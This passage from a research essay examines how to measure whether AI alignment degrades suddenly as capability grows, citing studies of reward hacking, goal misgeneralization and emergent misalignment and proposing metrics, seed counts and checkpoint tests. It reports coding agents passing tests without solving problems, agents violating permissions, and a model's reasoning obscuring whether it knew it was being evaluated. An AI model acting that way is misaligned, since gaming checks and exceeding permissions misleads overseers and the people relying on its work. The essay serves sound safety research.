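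The simpler score, the share of levels on which the agent gets the coin, is misleading without a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time and the standard agent only 3.63 percentage points more. That puts the standard agent only 8% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score, and *CoinRun* suggests that even this small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the standard agent's 59% would look like the score of an agent that tries to get the coin and often fails.

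The experiment also doesn't show whether such gaps arrive suddenly as agents improve. The researchers created the gap by moving the coin, and they could shrink it by changing the training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's goal. Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level. More varied training doesn't always work so easily. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

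### Reward hacking in language models

Two recent theoretical papers predict that the gap will grow with capability. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training compresses complicated human aims into a simple score, and that more capable models are better at finding behaviour that scores well without serving those aims. The paper defines the gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. This raises the scale problem again, because the subtraction only makes sense if both rewards use the same units. A definition it cites from Skalse and colleagues avoids the problem by counting something as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward, which tests whether the two rewards move in opposite directions.

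Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about agents that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, suitably limiting the agent's capability produces valuable results, and a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. The true value therefore rises with capability and later falls, and no increasing rescaling can remove that pattern. The theorem doesn't establish how steep the fall is. Marklund et al. also acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless.

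In most comparisons between current models, however, the more capable model is also better aligned. Much of this research uses coding agents, which can reward hack by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) finds that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking falls as the share of problems solved rises. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and used one 0.9% of the time. The stronger model was better on both measures, so we can't say whether capability or alignment improved more without choosing a scale. On the log-odds scale, the change in alignment isn't finite, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds.

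*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as a model's score on tests it can see minus its score on hidden tests. Models with higher MMLU scores have smaller gaps, though never zero. The choice of metric probably accounts for much of this trend. Nearly all the models score close to the maximum on the visible tests, so the gap is roughly a constant minus the hidden score. For example, two models that both score 98% on the visible tests, but 60% and 85% on the hidden ones, would have gaps of 38 and 13 points. The second model's gap is smaller only because it does better on the hidden tests, and the difference would be the same even if neither model had tried to cheat. The gap is therefore closer to another measure of capability than to a measure of alignment.

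The rates may also be falling because stronger models find fewer of the tasks hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of twenty coding tasks. More models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks, at the limit of what they could solve. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks at its limit and on no others. If 40 tasks out of 100 are at its limit, it cheats on 12% of the test. A stronger model with the same habit might find only 10 of those tasks hard, and would cheat on 3%. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that this may explain its results, and that hacking may be moving to harder tasks over time instead of declining. The exposure problem with agents has the opposite effect, because more competent agents have more chances to misbehave.

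Comparisons within one family of models remove some of these differences and give more support to the idea of a gap. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, calls this pair suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across models that also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

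*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three models through two stages of training, first on examples that contained some cheating and then by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 3% after the first stage to 17% after the second, which the paper describes as a jump. But each comparison uses only two points in training, and a steady rise between them would give the same numbers. To show a gap between capability and alignment by the test of opposite directions, the models would also have to improve at honest programming over the same period, on problems where cheating can't raise the score.

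Hacking may also be connected to worse behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks in training became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reported some of the same effect in a follow-up, though one reader commented that its error bars were rather wide.

None of these comparisons measures both capability and alignment with a continuous metric. *EvilGenie* and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compare the share of tasks solved with the share on which a model cheated, and *SpecBench* compares a difference between two test scores with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Pan and colleagues came closer in 2022 by using speed and commute time, which are both continuous, but their agents drove simulated cars and had none of a language model's general abilities.

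## How should an experiment on sudden generalization measure its results?

An experiment on sudden generalization should measure capability and alignment separately, over several seeds and at closely spaced checkpoints. Capability and alignment should each have an outcome score and a continuous score. Researchers should also work out beforehand what smooth improvement would look like under their scoring. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have set out to test for a sharp left turn, but several have measured parts of one.

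### The closest existing experiments

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) came closest to measuring whether the trained skill or alignment changes first. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and tracked the coding skill and the models' alignment on unrelated prompts. A judge scored the alignment of completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each model's average with that of a copy trained on secure code. Seven of the 24 runs became misaligned. On average, the models in those seven runs had learned 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before the gap in alignment became statistically significant.

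The measured onset therefore depends partly on the number of prompts in the test. Suppose the gap grows linearly to 1.2 points over 40 training steps. A test that can detect a gap of 0.5 points will detect it at about step 17. With eleven times as many prompts, the test could detect a gap of 0.15 points, which occurs at step 5. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score stayed flat until step 8 and then fell sharply, which is better evidence of a late change, but the flat stretch covers only the first few checkpoints. The skill was also narrow and the models were trained on it directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether capabilities generalize.

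*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) does test generalization. It used reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks where breaking a restriction could pay off, then tested them on new tasks and on a version with different documents and tools but the same underlying rules. Agents trained only on the tasks did more authorized work than before but also committed more profitable violations. This resembles a gap between capability and alignment, and it doesn't depend on a choice of scale because the experiment counted authorized work and violations separately. Safety training also transferred, reducing violations on 24 new tasks with different permissions while the agents did nearly as much real work. Comparing trained and untrained agents shows the direction of these changes but not how suddenly they happened.

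Two OpenAI studies reached different conclusions about how far alignment training generalizes. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned on similar tests, but that this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding good behaviour in realistic scenarios improved alignment on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains. Both results may be right, because the methods differ, but a researcher who used only tests close to the training data could not have seen the difference between them.

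Even with closely spaced checkpoints, researchers can mistake the cause of a sudden change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between training a model on risky financial advice and on safe advice, saving a copy every five steps. Misalignment seemed to vanish after 40 safe examples. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. The sudden change was real in the data, but the safety of the advice probably didn't cause it.

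### Fixing the metrics in advance

Suppose a team trains an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to repair software. It wants to know whether the model suddenly becomes good at an unpractised job, scheduling warehouse deliveries, and whether it stops respecting permissions at the same time. A delivery task has 20 steps and ends at the first mistake. At each step, the model chooses from about thirty actions, some of which use accounts it has no permission to use. The team decides on these measures before training:

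| | Outcome | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of tasks completed | Log-odds of a correct action at fixed decision points |
| Alignment | Violations per step and per episode | Log-odds of a forbidden action at fixed decision points |

The team tests every checkpoint on the same decision points, copied from recorded episodes, so a more competent model doesn't get a different test by reaching later steps. Because the list of actions is short, the team can add up the probabilities of all the forbidden ones. This avoids the main weakness of a log-probability margin, which is that it covers only a few scripted answers out of many possible bad ones. If the model reasons before acting, the team can sample its reasoning several times at each decision point and average the resulting action probabilities.

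Fixing the metrics in advance matters because a team that looks at enough curves will find a jump by chance. Four metrics and five cutoffs give 20 curves. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The team can still explore other metrics afterwards, but it should confirm anything it finds on new questions. Jerry Kaplan did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score had not moved, but two kinds had clearly shifted, so he wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results.

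Counting outcomes and averaging continuous scores can give quite different impressions of the same answers. Nadaf tested six checkpoints of a model trained on insecure code. For four of them, the interval around the misalignment rate included zero. But at all six, the average alignment score was 5 to 9 points below the original model's 94.3. A reader who saw only the rate could have concluded that nothing had happened at those four checkpoints. The average is not enough by itself either, because it doesn't show how often the model gave a very bad answer.

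The team should also avoid combining capability and alignment into one number. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, divides the gain in capability by the accumulated drift in alignment. This ratio would not change if both suddenly quadrupled. A gain of 10 with a drift of 2 gives 5, and so does a gain of 40 with a drift of 8.

Violations need two denominators because a competent agent keeps going for longer and has more chances to commit one. It also helps to record the step at which each violation happens. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) takes this approach to conversations, asking how the hazard rate of a safety failure changes from turn to turn. If the hazard at step j is h_j, the chance of getting through k steps without a violation is:

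survival to step k = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_k)

Comparing hazards at the same step number shows whether the agent is behaving worse or merely surviving to more dangerous steps.

Before using any of these measures, the team should check that they read zero when nothing has changed. Kaplan compares two independent samples of answers from the same model, which shows how much of the apparent drift is noise. He also fine-tunes models on known proportions of harmful advice to see how large a change the test can detect. The team could do the same by training copies of its model on known proportions of episodes with violations.

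### How many answers and how many runs?

A test with no violations doesn't establish a violation rate of zero. If the true rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. Nadaf's original model had a misalignment rate of 0, with an interval from 0 to 0. An interval calculated by resampling the answers always has zero width if none of them are misaligned. Nadaf's rates appear to come from 400 answers per model, since they are all multiples of 0.25%, and zero out of 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75%.

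Even 0.75% is optimistic if the answers come from only eight questions, because 50 answers to one question are not 50 independent trials. If there are m answers per question and any two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 400 answers, 50 per question, and a ρ of 0.2, the effective n is 37 and the bound rises to about 8%. For this reason, Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit, even though he writes six paraphrases of each one. He also found that most of the noise came from the models, not the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

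The choice of denominator also changes how much data the team needs. Excluding a violation rate of 0.1% per step takes 3,000 attempted steps, which could come from 150 full-length delivery tasks if the steps were independent. Excluding the same rate per episode takes 3,000 episodes. Comparing two low rates is harder than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the team would need about 2,300 independent trials at each checkpoint.

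The same arithmetic applies to seeds. If 30% of runs break through to a new skill, the chance of seeing at least one breakthrough in n runs is 1 − 0.7^n. That is 51% with two seeds, 94% with eight and 96% with nine, so a team that wants at least a 95% chance needs nine. If only 10% of runs break through, it needs 29.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how little two seeds per model can establish. The researchers call emergent misalignment consistent in the two models where both runs became misaligned and inconsistent in the three where only one did. Across all the models, 29% of runs became misaligned. If every run had that chance, we would expect about one model with two misaligned runs, five with one and six with none. The actual numbers were two, three and seven. The chances probably differed between models, because larger ones became more misaligned, but these labels could easily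 change with another pair of seeds.

Nine seeds are enough to show that breakthroughs happen, but too few to estimate precisely how often. If three of the nine runs break through, the 95% interval for the true share of runs that do so goes from about 7% to 70%. An experiment would need about 24 runs at each model size to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 30% at one size to 70% at the next.

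### Simulating a smooth improvement

The warehouse team runs nine seeds for 1,024 training updates each. It saves a copy of the model every eight updates, but at first tests only nine copies per run, on 400 tasks each. Saving a copy takes little compute compared with testing it. Each copy takes up about 16 gigabytes, so one run needs about 2 terabytes of storage.

Before looking at the results, the team calculates what it would see if nothing sudden happened. Suppose the log-odds of getting a step right rise in a straight line from 1 to 5 during training, which takes the success rate per step from 73% to 99.3%. If errors are independent, the share of 20-step tasks completed is the twentieth power of that rate, and it rises from 0.2% to 87%. The largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints depends on how many the team tests:

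| Checkpoints tested | Largest rise between neighbours |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 points |
| 5 | 32 points |
| 9 | 17 points |
| 17 | 9 points |

The simplest test of suddenness, which works under any metric, is to test more checkpoints. With only three, a perfectly smooth run seems to jump. As the team adds more, the largest rise between consecutive checkpoints shrinks towards zero, whereas a true jump of 50 points would stay at about 50.

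The simulation should include sampling noise. With 400 tasks per checkpoint, the difference between two completion rates near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so nine checkpoints could easily show a rise of about 25 points in a smooth run. The team can simulate a thousand runs, record the largest rise in each, and examine any real run whose largest rise exceeds 95% of those. It should repeat the simulation with tasks of unequal difficulty and correlated errors, because real models don't make independent errors at a constant rate.

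### Comparing a smooth curve with a break

To locate a sudden change more exactly, the team can fit three kinds of curve: a smooth S-shape, two separate lines with a jump between them, and two lines that meet at a kink. A curve that can place a break anywhere will usually fit the data better than one that can't, even if the break isn't real. So the team should fit the curves to the results from every other saved copy of the model and judge them on how well they predict the results from the copies in between.

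Only checkpoints tested during the change help distinguish a smooth curve from a jump. Suppose the smooth curve predicts a 50% completion rate at a held-out checkpoint, the jump predicts 10%, and the model completes half the tasks. Each task then provides an average of 0.51 nats of evidence for the smooth curve. With twenty independent tasks, the result would be about 27,000 times more probable under the smooth curve than under the jump. A thousand tasks at checkpoints before and after the change might not distinguish the two.

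Barez and colleagues describe another method, which fits a hidden Markov model to several training metrics and divides a training run into discrete phases. This can suggest which parts of the run to investigate. But the method assumes that discrete phases exist, so it could also divide a steady drift into phases, and it still needs to be compared with a smooth model.

If the whole change falls between two saved copies of the model, none of these comparisons can establish that it was a jump, because a steep enough S-curve will fit about as well. The team should then report the longest the change could have taken, for example "at most eight updates", and not claim a discontinuity.

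### What the team might find

Suppose six of the nine runs match the smooth simulation. Between the checkpoints where the model completes 8% and 70% of tasks, the share of episodes with a violation rises from 3.8% to 8.1%. But the rate per attempted step stays at 0.5%, and so does the probability of a forbidden action at the fixed decision points. The agents are getting further into their tasks and show no sign of having become less aligned.

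In the other three runs, capability follows the same smooth path, but the violation rate per step rises from 0.5% to 4% between two tested checkpoints. There are 15 untested checkpoints between them. The team can test the middle one and repeat this on the half that contains the rise, which takes only four more tests to narrow it down to two checkpoints eight updates apart. The log-odds of a forbidden action at the decision points rise at the same place, from −5.3 to −3.2, so longer episodes can't explain the change.

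The team has good evidence that alignment got worse within a few updates in three of the nine runs, while capability was improving. It has not found a sharp left turn, because capability didn't rise suddenly and the experiment tested only one task the model hadn't practised. Nine runs are also too few to estimate precisely how common this change is.

Other combinations of results would support different conclusions:

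| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome score jumps but the continuous score rises smoothly | The scoring rule or the spacing of checkpoints produced the jump | Whether the continuous score follows the skill that matters, and what the outcome means for users |
| Both scores have a kink at the same point | The rate of learning changed, or the training data did | Whether it is a kink or a tight bend, and whether the model learned the skill or the test format |
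| The seeds form two clusters under both scores | Runs differ in what they learned, and the result of a single run is partly luck | How the chance of success changes with scale |
| Capability rises while alignment falls | A separation that no rescaling of the two curves can remove | Whether it was sudden, and whether the model recognized the alignment test |
| Answers change abruptly but internal measures move steadily | Something kept a gradual change out of the answers | Which measure better predicts behaviour in use |
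| No violations at any checkpoint | A rate below about 3/n on prompts like these | Rarer violations and behaviour the prompts don't cover |

### Can a continuous score miss the harmful behaviour?

Kaplan's experiment is a clear example of the fifth pattern. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Internal measurements shifted steadily as that share rose. But the answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and they changed at 90%. A judge using a seven-point scale missed the gradual shift, as did one that labelled answers as aligned or not. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same models' answers shifted steadily.

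A finer scale doesn't help, then, if the change hasn't reached the answers. The team should test its models with reasoning both on and off, and it could also track internal measures, though these can mislead too. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which the size of the training gradients peaked well before behaviour changed, which would make such a peak an early warning. In their own experiment, Rao and colleagues found no clear peak. A measure of sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes did spike in the first round of harmful training, but not in later rounds. They conclude that such signals don't consistently track misaligned behaviour.

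Better scores at late checkpoints are also ambiguous under any metric. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, a model's reasoning in some scenarios made it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. For these reasons, a continuous score should supplement the count of violations, never replace it, and experimenters should keep counting violations even when the continuous score is flat.

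### Is the plan too expensive for frontier models?

Zhao and colleagues say that training many seeds is prohibitively expensive at large scale, and no developer is likely to train a frontier model nine times to study variation between seeds. Dense checkpoints are more practical, because a developer can save many copies of the model during training and test only those around a suspicious change.

Developers can replace some of the seeds with what Barez and colleagues call forked runs, which take less compute. The developer starts several continuations from one saved copy and changes a single factor in each, such as the order of the data. Nine forks over the last tenth of training use 90% of the compute of one full run, whereas eight additional full runs would use 800%. However, forks share everything that happened before the split. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that runs separated early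 can reach quite different solutions, while runs separated late tend to reach similar ones. If all nine forks develop a skill at the same point, the cause may lie in the training they share, and a new seed might still behave differently.

Many experiments don't need a frontier model, though. Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs had only about 40 steps, so they could have run more seeds for at least the smaller models. For a single frontier run, the developer can still fix the metrics in advance, simulate a smooth improvement and report bounds on rare violations, but it can't tell whether a jump would happen at the same point in another run.

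### Does it matter if the jump is only in the score?

A sudden jump in an outcome score often matters, because the score may measure exactly what people are worried about. Suppose an intrusion into a company's network takes 20 steps, and every step has to work. If an AI system's success rate per step rises from 73% to 98%, the share of attempts that succeed rises from 0.2% to 67%. The company would face a sudden increase in successful attacks even if the skill behind each step had improved smoothly.

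A developer deciding whether to release the system should use the outcome score, with a limit set in advance, while a researcher testing whether the model changed suddenly should use the continuous score. If the rise in the outcome score comes from multiplying the success rates of many steps, defenders could sharply cut the share of successful attacks by making even a few steps much harder.
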